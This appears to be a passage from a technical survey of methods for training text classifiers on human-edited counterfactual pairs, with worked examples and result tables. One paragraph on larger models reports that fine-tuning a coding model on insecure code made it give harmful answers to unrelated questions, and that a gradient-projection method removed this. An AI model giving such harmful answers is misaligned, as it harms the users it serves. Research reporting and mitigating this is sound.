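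Teney and colleagues define the target at a text $x_i$ as $x_j - x_i$, the vector from that text to its counterpart $x_j$, though their printed expansion has $x_i - x_j$ where it should have $x_j - x_i$. If $f$ is the positive score, their target is correct at a negative text but has the wrong sign at a positive text, where it points towards the negative version. There, a classifier would lower the loss by raising the positive score as the review became more negative. The formula above avoids this by using the vector from the negative text to the positive text as the target at both.

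The loss also constrains more than the expansion does. The expansion involves only the part of the gradient along the edit. A part at right angles to the edit does not change the approximate difference between the two scores, but it still lowers the cosine. A loss of zero therefore means that, near the training text, only the edited features affect the score.

### An example with two features

Suppose an encoder represents each review by two numbers. The first, the wording feature, is 1 for praise and −1 for blame. The second, the genre feature, is 1 for a romance and −1 for a horror film. A positive review of a romance is at (1, 1), and its edited, negative version is at (−1, 1).

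A classifier with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1 gives the two reviews scores of 1 and −1. It labels both correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.31 on each. A classifier with weights (1, 0) and no bias gives exactly the same scores and therefore has the same loss. The two classifiers differ only on other reviews, such as praise of a horror film, at (1, −1). The first classifier, which uses genre, scores this review −1 and gets the label wrong, while the second, which ignores genre, scores it 1.

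The gradient loss separates the two classifiers using the original pair alone. The target is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The classifier that uses genre has weights (1, 1), whose cosine with the target is 0.71, so its loss is 0.29. The classifier with weights (1, 0) has a loss of zero. If the sign of the target were reversed, the first classifier's loss would be 1.71, and weights of (−1, 0), which get both labels wrong, would have the lowest loss.

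Pooled training on many such pairs also drives a linear model's genre weight towards zero, so the gradient loss adds little for linear models. Teney and colleagues expect it to help with neural networks, which have many more ways to fit the same labels.

### Causal features that the edit leaves alone

The gradient loss does not distinguish spurious features from causal features that the editor happened not to change. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. The target is zero in every component that the edit left unchanged, so the loss reaches zero only if the gradient is also zero there, whatever the component represents.

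The example shows this if the second number represents negation instead of genre, with 1 for a review without "not" and −1 for a review with it. Negation reverses the meaning of praise and blame, so the correct score is the product of the two numbers. The edit between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) changes only the words of praise or blame. The input gradient of the product is (1, 1) at the positive text and (1, −1) at the negative one, so the loss is 0.29 at both, even though this classifier labels every review correctly. A classifier that ignores negation has zero loss but gets "not good" wrong. The gradient loss therefore worsens the problem that incomplete edits cause in pooled training.

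More varied edits help but do not remove the difficulty. When a linear classifier cannot satisfy every pair at once, the average loss is lowest when its weights are proportional to the average of the normalized edit vectors. If nine pairs in ten edit one causal feature and the tenth edits another, the loss is lowest when the weights on those features are in the ratio 9 to 1, regardless of how well each feature predicts the label.

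Even with complete edits, the gradient loss can favour the wrong weights. In Joshi and He's linear model, the ideal edit shifts the causal features by twice their mean, so the loss favours weights proportional to the means, however noisy each feature is. The best classifier divides each mean by the feature's variance, which gives noisier features less weight. Suppose two causal features have means of 1 and variances of 1 and 4. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.25, but the loss favours equal weights and assigns the best classifier a penalty of 0.14.

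In *Counterfactual Gradient Alignment*, Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2026) propose a looser loss that constrains the model only along the direction of the edit. They compute the rate of change $d$ of the logit for the text's own label along the unit vector from the text to its edited version. This rate should be negative, and the simplest form of their loss is $\max(0, d)$. In the example above, this loss is zero for weights of both (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because it constrains only the direction of the edit, it does not remove unedited features, whether causal or spurious.

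### Several classes, extra cost and the meaning of "input"

With more than two classes, a pair gives information about only some of the logits. When a worker turns an entailment into a contradiction, the entailment logit should fall along the edit and the contradiction logit should rise, but the edit does not determine what the neutral logit should do. Teney and colleagues apply the loss only to the gradient of a class for which they have an example. They use logits because the probability of a class depends on every logit. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

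$$\nabla p_k = p_k\left(\nabla z_k - \sum_m p_m \nabla z_m\right),$$

so a loss on the gradient of $p_k$ would also constrain the classes about which the pair gives no information. The sign rule applies here too. For the logit of a text's own class, the target must point from the edited version to the text.

Gradient supervision makes training slower. An ordinary training step uses one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the parameter gradient. Gradient supervision first needs a backward pass to compute the input gradient, then has to differentiate a loss on that gradient with respect to the parameters, which involves second derivatives. According to Teney and colleagues, this adds two backward passes through the whole model for each batch.

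For text, Teney and colleagues treat the vector that an encoder computes as the input, because words themselves cannot be subtracted. In their sentiment model, this vector is the average of 50-dimensional word vectors. Both versions of the example about the film and its soundtrack have twelve words. The nine unchanged words cancel in the subtraction, so the target is one twelfth of the sum of "great" minus "bad", "loved" minus "hated" and "great" minus "weak".

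That model applies a single linear layer to the average, so its input gradient has the same direction for every review. The word vectors start from random values and change during training. Much of the loss's effect must therefore come from moving the word vectors so that words of praise and words of blame differ along the classifier's weight vector. In Teney and colleagues' experiments on photographs, by contrast, the inputs were fixed features from a pretrained image network.

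### Results with small models

For sentiment, Teney and colleagues trained on all 3,414 IMDb originals and edits. They cut every review to at most 32 tokens, trained six copies of the model and averaged their logits. For natural language inference, they trained a small network over averaged word vectors on the SNLI originals and edits. In both cases they first tuned the model without the new loss, then chose $\lambda$ on the validation set. The table gives accuracy in per cent. They did not train the models on Amazon, Twitter, Yelp or MNLI.

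| Test set | Originals only | Pooled training | Pooled training and gradient loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb originals | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| IMDb edits | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Amazon | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| Twitter | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Yelp | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| SNLI originals | 42.0 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| SNLI edits | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| MNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 |

The gradient loss outperformed pooled training on all eight test sets, but its gains on sentiment disappeared when Teney and colleagues matched the pairs at random. They also varied the amount of sentiment data, and the loss again clearly outperformed pooled training.

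The gradient loss improved sentiment accuracy much less than training on the edits did. Pooled training raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33.4 points, and the gradient loss added another 2.5, or about 12 of the 488 edited reviews in the test set. On Amazon, the gradient loss added 0.8 points, or 16 of the 2,000 sampled reviews. Teney and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs, although averaging six models reduces that variation.

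On inference, the gains over pooled training are larger, at 3.4 to 5.3 points, but pooled training had made the model worse than training on the originals alone. The gradient loss gained only 0.8 points on MNLI over the model trained only on originals. Teney and colleagues suggest that the edited sentences are unnatural enough to remove easy cues, and that the loss makes up for this. The inference model is also weak, with scores not far above the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. When trained only on originals, it did better on edits than on other originals, which is the reverse of the usual pattern, and Teney and colleagues do not comment on this.

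Cutting the reviews to 32 tokens probably affected the sentiment results as well. If a worker's changes all come after the 32nd token, the model receives the same text twice with opposite labels, and the target vector is zero. Qiu and colleagues allowed 350 tokens for the same reviews.

The best value of $\lambda$ was 20 for sentiment and 0.01 for inference, a 2,000-fold difference, so anyone applying the loss to a new model has to search a wide range of weights.

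### The re-test on pretrained models

Qiu and colleagues tested gradient supervision on BERT, RoBERTa, Sentence-BERT and T5. They used the same human edits and put each original in the same batch as its edits. The figures are out-of-distribution accuracy averaged over four test sets for sentiment and five for inference.

| Model | Sentiment, pooled | Sentiment, gradient loss | Inference, pooled | Inference, gradient loss |
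|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.3 | 86.6 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa | 87.7 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| Sentence-BERT | 85.1 | 84.3 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| T5 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 63.7 | 63.2 |

The gradient loss did better than pooled training in five of the eight comparisons and worse in three. The largest gain was 1.5 points, for BERT on inference, and the largest drop was 1.9 points, for T5 on sentiment. Several differences are too small to mean much. For example, BERT's 0.3-point gain on sentiment is an average over test sets where accuracy varied by one to two points between runs.

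The results behind the averages are also uneven. RoBERTa's gain on inference came mainly from the negation test, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 51.4%. On the word-overlap test, its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.2%. BERT showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3.7 points on word overlap and losing 1.6 on negation. If the loss made models rely on a fixed set of causal features, it would probably not help one model with negation and harm another.

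Part of the remaining gain may come from paired batching. Against Qiu and colleagues' control, paired batches with cross-entropy alone, the gradient loss was ahead in only two of the eight comparisons, by 0.7 points for BERT on inference and 0.3 for RoBERTa on sentiment. In the other six it was level or behind. (This takes T5's inference average for the control as 63.2, the mean of its five published accuracies, where the printed average is 62.8.)

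### Why the results are mixed

The incomplete-edit problem does not explain the pattern well. It should hurt most on inference, where edits leave more causal features unchanged, but in the re-test the gradient loss changed accuracy by an average of +0.6 points on inference and −0.5 on sentiment. The original experiments also showed larger gains over pooled training on inference.

A better explanation may be that pretrained models represent texts differently. When a text's vector is the average of its word vectors, the unchanged words cancel in the difference between the original and edited texts. BERT and the other pretrained models compute each word's vector from the whole text, so changing "gripping" to "dull" also changes the vector for "horror". The difference between the two representations then no longer isolates the edit, and it can include spurious features. Fan and colleagues designed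 their across-part penalty in response to the same weakness. The target also changes as the model trains, so a network can lower the loss by rearranging its representations without changing which words it relies on.

The straight-line approximation is also weaker in these models, because cross-entropy pushes the representations of differently labelled texts apart and the approximation gets worse as they separate. Teney and colleagues argue that the approximation is reasonable because the two texts lie close together, but this is truer of the texts' words than of their representations.

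Tuning may account for some of the rest. Qiu and colleagues list the settings they chose for their own method, but not the weight they gave the gradient loss. T5's results with that loss look unstable. Its accuracy on IMDb itself had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over ten runs, compared with 2.0 with pooled training. A few failed runs could have pulled down the average, and a different weight might have prevented them.

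Erskine and colleagues found similarly mixed results with small averaged-word models and at most 500 training texts. On IMDb, gradient supervision reached 75.8% and cross-entropy 75.4%, a difference about as large as the reported variation. On AG News, a four-topic news dataset, gradient supervision scored 71.0% with one set of machine-generated edits and 70.3% with another, against 69.1% for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy score is the same for both sets of edits, which implies that this baseline trained without them, so the comparison does not show that the gradient loss is better than pooled training.

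Their looser loss did better on AG News, at 75.3% and 77.8%, but much worse on IMDb, at 67.6%. When only half of the 500 training texts had an edited version, gradient supervision fell to 53.9% on IMDb and below 30% on AG News, both close to chance. The best IMDb result came before training had taken effect, which suggests a numerical failure more than a weaker signal.

Research on human rationales, the words annotators highlight to justify a label, has also produced mixed results. Rationales are similar to gradient supervision because they indicate which words should matter to the model. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) cites evidence that aligning a model's attributions (estimates of how much each word contributed to the output) with rationales can improve out-of-distribution accuracy, but it also cites work that reports difficulties. *Learning from Sufficient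 Rationales* (2025) cites a finding that rationales do not necessarily help on text from another domain.

### Larger models

Teney and colleagues left large language models to future work. The largest model in the re-test has 250 million parameters, and recent research on larger models has mostly used gradients for other purposes. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) penalises the size of the first and second derivatives of a model's layers. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in every direction, whereas gradient supervision specifies one direction in which the score should change.

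*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a much larger model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning such a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper's method, GRASP, uses gradient projection to keep the model from learning this side effect. It removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance gained from fine-tuning, without using edited pairs to identify spurious features.

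## Contrastive losses that separate a text from its edited version

A contrastive loss compares the representations of several texts, whereas gradient supervision specifies how a model's score should change between the two members of a pair. The contrastive loss needs no second derivatives, because it uses only vectors the model already computes. Edited pairs also make the comparison unusually informative, since the text most similar to a review is often its own edited version, which has the opposite label.

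### The triplet, InfoNCE and supervised contrastive losses

The triplet loss compares three texts: an anchor, a positive (a text that should end up close to it) and a negative (a text that should end up far from it). If $d$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is a chosen margin, the loss for anchor $a$, positive $p$ and negative $n$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

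The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin. For example, the anchor might be "a gripping horror film", the positive "a gripping romance" and the negative "a dull horror film". If the positive is at a distance of 0.4, the negative is at 0.3 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6. The anchor has the same genre as the negative but not the positive, so the loss rises if the model's representations give more weight to genre and falls if they give more weight to the difference between "gripping" and "dull".

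InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the anchor with many negatives at once. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of two representations, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and $\tau$ for a positive number called the temperature. For anchor $i$ with positive $p$ and negatives $n$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}/\tau}}$$

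This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the positive from a set of candidates, with the similarities divided by $\tau$ as the logits. Researchers first used it without labels. In work on images, the positive is an altered copy of the anchor image, and every other image in the batch is a negative, even if it shows the same kind of object.

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used labels to correct this. Every text or image with the anchor's label becomes a positive, and only those with other labels are negatives. If $P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$, their loss is

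$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The denominator sums over every other example in the batch, including the positives. Averaging over the positives outside the logarithm gave 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, compared with 67.4% for averaging inside it.

### Hard negatives and temperature

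A hard negative is one that the model places close to the anchor. Random negatives are mostly easy, because two unrelated reviews with opposite labels also differ in film, genre, length and style, and a model can separate them by any of these. A label-flipping edit shares nearly all its words with the original, so the model initially places the two close together and can separate them only through the words that the editor changed. Methods based on the triplet loss usually have to search the data for hard negatives, but edited pairs already contain them. A label-preserving edit can serve as a positive because it differs from the original only in something that should not matter, as an altered copy of an image does.

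The temperature controls how far the loss concentrates on hard negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that negative $n$ receives the following share of the total push away from the anchor:

$$r_{in} = \frac{e^{s_{in}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the negatives. Consider a review with eight negatives: its own edit, at a similarity of 0.9, and seven unrelated reviews at 0.4. At a temperature of 0.07, the edit receives 99% of the push. At 0.3 it receives 43%, at 0.7 it receives 23%, and as the temperature grows without limit its share falls to one eighth. The concentration also fades during training, because once the edit is no closer to the anchor than the other negatives are, it is no longer a hard one.

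As the temperature approaches zero, the loss becomes a triplet loss with no margin that uses only the nearest negative, and Wang and Liu's image models learned nothing useful from it. As the temperature approaches infinity, the loss weights all negatives equally, and accuracy was much lower than with the ordinary loss. Accuracy recovered when Wang and Liu used only the hardest negatives.

Low temperatures also cause a problem in training without labels, because they push an image's nearest neighbours away hardest, and those neighbours often show the same kind of object. An edited text with a correct label avoids this problem because its label differs from the original's. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) accordingly uses a lower temperature to separate fine-grained classes and a higher one for broad classes.

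### How PairCFR works

Joshi and He found that models neglect unedited causal features in pooled training, and Qiu and colleagues designed PairCFR to counter this.

1. The program fills each batch with complete groups. For sentiment, a batch of 16 holds eight reviews and their eight edits. For inference, a batch of 30 holds six sentence pairs with four edits each.
2. The model computes one representation for each text.
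3. The program computes the cross-entropy loss from these representations in the usual way.
4. Each text in turn serves as the anchor. Its positives are the other texts in the batch with the same label, and its negatives are all texts with a different label, its own edit among them.
5. The program adds the two losses, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

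The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the InfoNCE formula averaged over the anchor's positives. Its denominator leaves out the other positives, which Khosla and colleagues' version includes, so raising the anchor's similarity to one positive does not increase the loss for another.

When people edit reviews to reverse their sentiment, each pair contains one positive and one negative review. In a batch of eight pairs, each anchor therefore has seven positives, all unrelated reviews with the same sentiment, and eight negatives, including the other review in its pair.

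Qiu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ by grid search on the validation set. For sentiment, $\lambda$ was between 0.7 and 0.9, so most of the weight was on the contrastive term, and the temperature was 0.07 for RoBERTa and T5, 0.3 for BERT and 0.7 for Sentence-BERT. For inference, $\lambda$ was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the temperature between 0.7 and 0.9.

### Whether other negatives restore the unedited features

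Qiu and colleagues argue that the contrastive term makes the model use features that the editors did not change. They take a linear encoder, which computes the representation $z = W^T x$ from a vector of features $x$, and find how much each negative contributes to the gradient:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}}{\partial W}\right|_{s_{in}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, P_{in}\,\big(x_i x_n^T + x_n x_i^T\big)\, W$$

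Here $P_{in}$ is the probability that the loss assigns to negative $n$, averaged over the positives. The matrix in brackets has an entry for every pair of an anchor feature and a negative feature, so the update involves the whole text and not only the edited words. They accept that the anchor's own edited version directs the model to the edited features. The remaining negatives differ from the anchor in both edited and unedited features, and they argue that comparing the anchor with these negatives makes the model use both.

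The argument has gaps even for a linear encoder. It replaces cosine similarity with a dot product on the assumption that the vectors' lengths cancel in the derivative, which they generally do not. More importantly, it accounts only for the negatives. In a batch of complete pairs, every unrelated negative comes with a partner that has the anchor's label and the negative's unedited features. Pushing the anchor away from the negative raises the weight on any unedited feature in which they differ, but pulling the anchor towards the partner lowers that weight again.

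In a small example of the net effect, two numbers describe each text, one for a feature that the workers edit and one for a feature they leave alone. The batch contains a positive text at (1, 1) with its edit at (−1, 1), and a negative text at (−1, −1) with its edit at (1, −1). For the anchor (1, 1), the only positive is (1, −1), and the negatives are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The table gives the contrastive loss, computed with cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.3, for three encoders that multiply the two features by different weights.

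| Weight on edited feature | Weight on unedited feature | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.003 |

The other three anchors give the same values by symmetry. The loss is lowest when the encoder ignores the unedited feature, and pooled training with cross-entropy also leads the encoder to ignore it. As Joshi and He explained for least squares, this is because the unedited feature has no relation to the label across complete pairs. If the contrastive term did restore neglected causal features, it would also restore genre, since editors leave that unchanged too.

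This does not show that PairCFR fails in practice. Workers edit different features in different texts, so most causal features keep some relation to the label, and a contrastive loss may help a network use that relation. The loss may also help for reasons unrelated to editing, since adding one to training on unedited reviews also raised out-of-distribution accuracy. However, the chosen temperatures fit Qiu and colleagues' explanation poorly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sentiment models depend too much on edited words and so need stronger regularisation from a low temperature and a high $\lambda$. But a low temperature concentrates the loss on the nearest negative, which early in training is usually the anchor's own edit, and by their own account that comparison favours the edited words.

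### Results against pooled training

Qiu and colleagues tested PairCFR with the same four models and human edits used to test gradient supervision and ECF. The tables give out-of-distribution accuracy and its standard deviation across runs.

| Sentiment | Amazon | Yelp | Twitter | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pooled | 86.4 ± 0.8 | 89.9 ± 1.0 | 83.3 ± 2.7 | 85.7 ± 1.0 | 86.3 |
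| BERT, PairCFR | 86.8 ± 0.7 | 91.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 86.8 ± 1.0 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, pooled | 88.5 ± 0.6 | 92.2 ± 0.9 | 83.4 ± 1.8 | 86.5 ± 1.0 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, PairCFR | 89.6 ± 0.3 | 93.4 ± 0.3 | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 88.6 ± 0.4 | 89.9 |
| Sentence-BERT, pooled | 83.9 ± 0.4 | 87.9 ± 0.7 | 85.9 ± 0.7 | 82.8 ± 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Sentence-BERT, PairCFR | 84.6 ± 0.2 | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 86.3 ± 0.4 | 84.3 ± 0.8 | 85.9 |
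| T5, pooled | 88.7 ± 0.9 | 92.6 ± 0.9 | 85.6 ± 1.2 | 85.5 ± 1.3 | 88.1 |
| T5, PairCFR | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.6 | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 88.6 ± 1.0 | 89.8 |

| Inference | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Negation | Spelling | Word overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pooled | 58.5 ± 1.6 | 60.8 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 3.1 | 54.0 ± 2.7 | 54.7 ± 3.3 | 52.7 |
| BERT, PairCFR | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 62.3 ± 0.4 | 39.2 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.9 | 55.6 |
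| RoBERTa, pooled | 70.4 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 45.8 ± 4.2 | 67.4 ± 1.3 | 64.8 ± 1.5 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa, PairCFR | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 72.1 ± 0.8 | 55.2 ± 2.0 | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 65.9 ± 1.4 | 66.8 |
| Sentence-BERT, pooled | 55.9 ± 1.6 | 58.7 ± 2.0 | 35.1 ± 1.2 | 53.3 ± 1.1 | 54.9 ± 2.1 | 51.6 |
| Sentence-BERT, PairCFR | 57.2 ± 0.8 | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 37.3 ± 2.4 | 54.4 ± 0.7 | 56.8 ± 1.2 | 53.3 |
| T5, pooled | 70.2 ± 0.7 | 71.6 ± 0.8 | 45.1 ± 3.9 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 63.7 |
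| T5, PairCFR | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 0.6 | 46.3 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 0.1 | 67.4 ± 0.3 | 65.0 |

PairCFR was ahead in all 36 comparisons, while neither gradient supervision nor ECF was ahead in every one. Its average gain was 0.8 to 2.2 points on sentiment and 1.2 to 3.0 on inference. Part of this gain comes from paired batching rather than the contrastive term. Qiu and colleagues ran paired t-tests against pooled training, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in 14 of the 16 sentiment comparisons but only 11 of the 20 inference comparisons, including just one of five for BERT.

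The largest gain is RoBERTa's 9.4 points on the negation test. Without that test, RoBERTa's average gain on inference would be 1.3 points instead of 3.0. Qiu and colleagues report T5's accuracy on Twitter as 87.9% in their main comparison but 87.0% in their ablation, though both figures should come from the same runs. With the lower figure, T5's sentiment average would be 89.6%.

PairCFR also made the results more stable, lowering most standard deviations. The gains were larger when training data was scarce. When Qiu and colleagues trained BERT on 100 examples for natural language inference, PairCFR scored about six points higher than the other methods on the spelling test.

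### Batch size, the neutral class and the number of edits

Qiu and colleagues varied the batch size to test their account of the other negatives, using 2 to 64 texts for BERT on sentiment and 5 to 60 for T5 on inference. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly. They conclude that a moderate number of unrelated negatives broadens the features the model uses, while too many dilute the information in the edits. In a sentiment batch of 64, for example, the anchor's own edit is one of 32 negatives.

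The result fits their account, but it also fits other explanations. A sentiment batch of two contains one original and its edit, so no anchor has a positive to be pulled toward. Larger batches add positives as well as negatives, and they change how the cross-entropy part of the training behaves. Khosla and colleagues describe the benefit of more negatives as a general property of contrastive losses, with or without edited pairs.

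Leaving out one class had a clearer effect. In natural language inference, Qiu and colleagues removed neutral examples from the contrastive term but kept them in the cross-entropy loss. BERT's average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 53.9% to 55.6%, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 73.3% to 75.4%. The differences were significant on all six test sets. Qiu and colleagues explain that a hypothesis can be neutral in very many ways, so neutral examples have little in common for a model to learn, but the supervised contrastive loss pulls them all into one cluster.

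For the BERT result in the table above, PairCFR left neutral examples out of the contrastive term. When they were included, its lead over pooled training fell from 2.9 points to 1.2, and its lead over paired batches with cross-entropy alone was only 0.4 points.

The last of these experiments varied the number of edits per original, using T5 on inference.

| Training data | SNLI | MNLI matched | Word overlap | Average out-of-distribution |
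|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit per original (3,300 texts) | 74.5 | 65.2 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Two edits (4,900) | 76.1 | 66.6 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| Three edits (6,400) | 78.0 | 68.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Four edits (8,300) | 80.1 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| Unedited examples (20,000) | 85.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise to diversity, because each of the four edits changes a different sentence or targets a different label. But the training set also grows with the number of edits, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of size. A fairer test would keep the training set the same size by using fewer originals when each has more edits.

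They also point out that training on 8,300 texts in edited groups worked better than training on more than twice as many unedited texts. Almost all of the advantage comes from the word-overlap test, where the difference is 14 points. On the other four out-of-distribution sets, models trained on edited data average 63.9% and models trained on unedited data average 63.3%. Edits probably help on the word-overlap test because an edited hypothesis shares most of its words with the original whatever its label, so overlap no longer predicts entailment.

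### Generated positives and negatives

The human edits flip the label, so PairCFR has no edited positives. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) generates a positive and a negative for every original and trains with a triplet loss. To find which words matter to the label, it deletes all the words of one part of speech at a time and treats that part of speech as irrelevant if the accuracy of a fine-tuned classifier hardly falls. For film reviews, the relevant parts of speech were verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. To make a positive from a review, it replaces eight words from the other parts of speech, such as "the" or "for", with a placeholder for an unknown word, and it chooses new words to replace in each pass through the data. To make a negative, it uses GPT-4o-mini to flip the label by changing a few words in the relevant parts of speech.

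Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[d(x_i, x_i^+) - d(x_i, x_i^-)\big] + \alpha\Big)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the positive and negative for original $x_i$, $m$ is the number of originals and $\alpha$ is the margin. The comparison with zero applies to the average and not to each triplet, so one well-separated triplet can make up for another that is not separated at all. As in PairCFR, a weight $\lambda$ balances this loss against cross-entropy, and Bae and colleagues set it to 0.9 for both film reviews and inference.

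The positives have a limited effect on spurious features such as genre. The method never hides "horror" or "romance" because they are nouns, which it classes as relevant. The positives therefore make the model less sensitive to function words, but only the negatives weaken the link between genre and label, because they usually keep the genre while reversing the sentiment.

Bae and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large and averaged their results over three seeds, but did not report the variation. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy on four datasets for sentiment and two difficult subsets of MNLI for natural language inference.

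| Training | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Pooled training on human edits | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| Pooled training on GPT edits | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| SALAD | 92.2 | 74.5 |

SALAD gained 2.6 points on sentiment and 5.7 on inference over pooled training on the same kind of generated edits, but it adds both the masked positives and the triplet loss. No run used the positives without the loss, so the loss's separate contribution can't be determined from the table. Bae and colleagues replaced their positives with paraphrases or randomly altered copies, and sentiment accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 92.2%, so how the positives are made matters little for sentiment. On a third task, detecting sexist posts, SALAD scored 88.5% on human-edited posts, against 91.8% for pooled training on human edits. The two scored about the same on tweets from another source.

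In *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference Models*, Yang, Hwang and So (2024) test the contrastive term more directly. For each original sentence pair, they generate three new pairs, one for each label, that share its premise or hypothesis. They make some by replacing a noun with a related one, such as "musician" with "guitarist", and others with a T5 model whose output they filter with a classifier. InfoNCE then compares the original only with its own three new pairs, treating the one with the same label as the positive and the other two as negatives. The contrastive training comes before the cross-entropy training.

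On the human-edited SNLI test pairs, adding the generated data raised BERT's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.9%, and the contrastive step raised it to 57.8%. RoBERTa rose from 59.8% to 66.3% with the data and to 66.6% with the contrastive step, a further gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.6. On MNLI the contrastive step added between 0.6 and 1.0 points. These gains are small, but the method achieves them without the unrelated negatives that Qiu and colleagues' explanation depends on.

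*Advancing Transformers' Capabilities in Commonsense Reasoning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies a contrastive loss to Com2Sense, a set of paired statements in which a small change turns a true statement into a false one. The loss is meant to push the two representations apart, but the printed formula divides the pair's similarity term by a sum containing only that term, so the ratio is always one and the loss is always zero. Either the code differs from the formula or the loss had no effect. InfoNCE needs a positive pair for its numerator, and two texts with opposite labels don't provide one.

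Their reported gain is also hard to interpret. Pair consistency rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, but they added a second step at the same time, which randomly labeled one statement "true" and the other "false" whenever the model gave both the same answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the contrastive loss accounts for about 8.8 points of the gain. Accuracy on single statements is a better guide because the random step doesn't change it on average. A pair with identical answers has one correct answer before the step and an average of one after it. Single-statement accuracy rose 2.7 points, from 79.4% to 82.1%.

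### Contrast between questions in the output

A contrastive loss can also compare the members of a pair using the model's answer probabilities instead of its representations. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021) does this for models that answer questions about a passage. An instance bundle is a group of closely related questions with different answers. One example uses a passage about two plant genera, Marsilea with about 65 species and Brabejum with one. The question "Is the Marsilea or the Brabejum the genus of more individual species of plants?" has the answer "Marsilea", and replacing "more" with "less" changes it to "Brabejum".

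Ordinary training takes one question and normalises over possible answers, so that raising the probability of the right answer lowers the others. The question-conditional loss takes one answer $a$ and normalises over the questions in the bundle $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QC}} = -\log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{q' \in B} p(a \mid q')}$$

Suppose a model gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.8 for the "more" question and 0.6 for the "less" question, because it largely ignores the word that differs. The question-conditional loss, which contains both probabilities in one term, is $-\log(0.8/1.4) = 0.56$. If the probability for the "less" question falls to 0.1, this loss falls to $-\log(0.8/0.9) = 0.12$. The ordinary loss on the "more" question stays at 0.22 because it depends only on that question.

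The new loss does not work by itself. If the model gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.02 for the right question and 0.001 for the wrong one, the loss is only 0.05, although the model will almost certainly answer with something else. Dua and colleagues therefore add it to the ordinary loss with equal weight. They train T5 with the ordinary loss first, then with both. Continuing with the ordinary loss alone gave no improvement, so the extra training steps do not explain the gains.

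The four other versions tested are an answer-conditional loss, which keeps the question fixed and normalises over the answers in the bundle, and three losses that combine questions and answers. The comparison method is unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each wrong answer separately.

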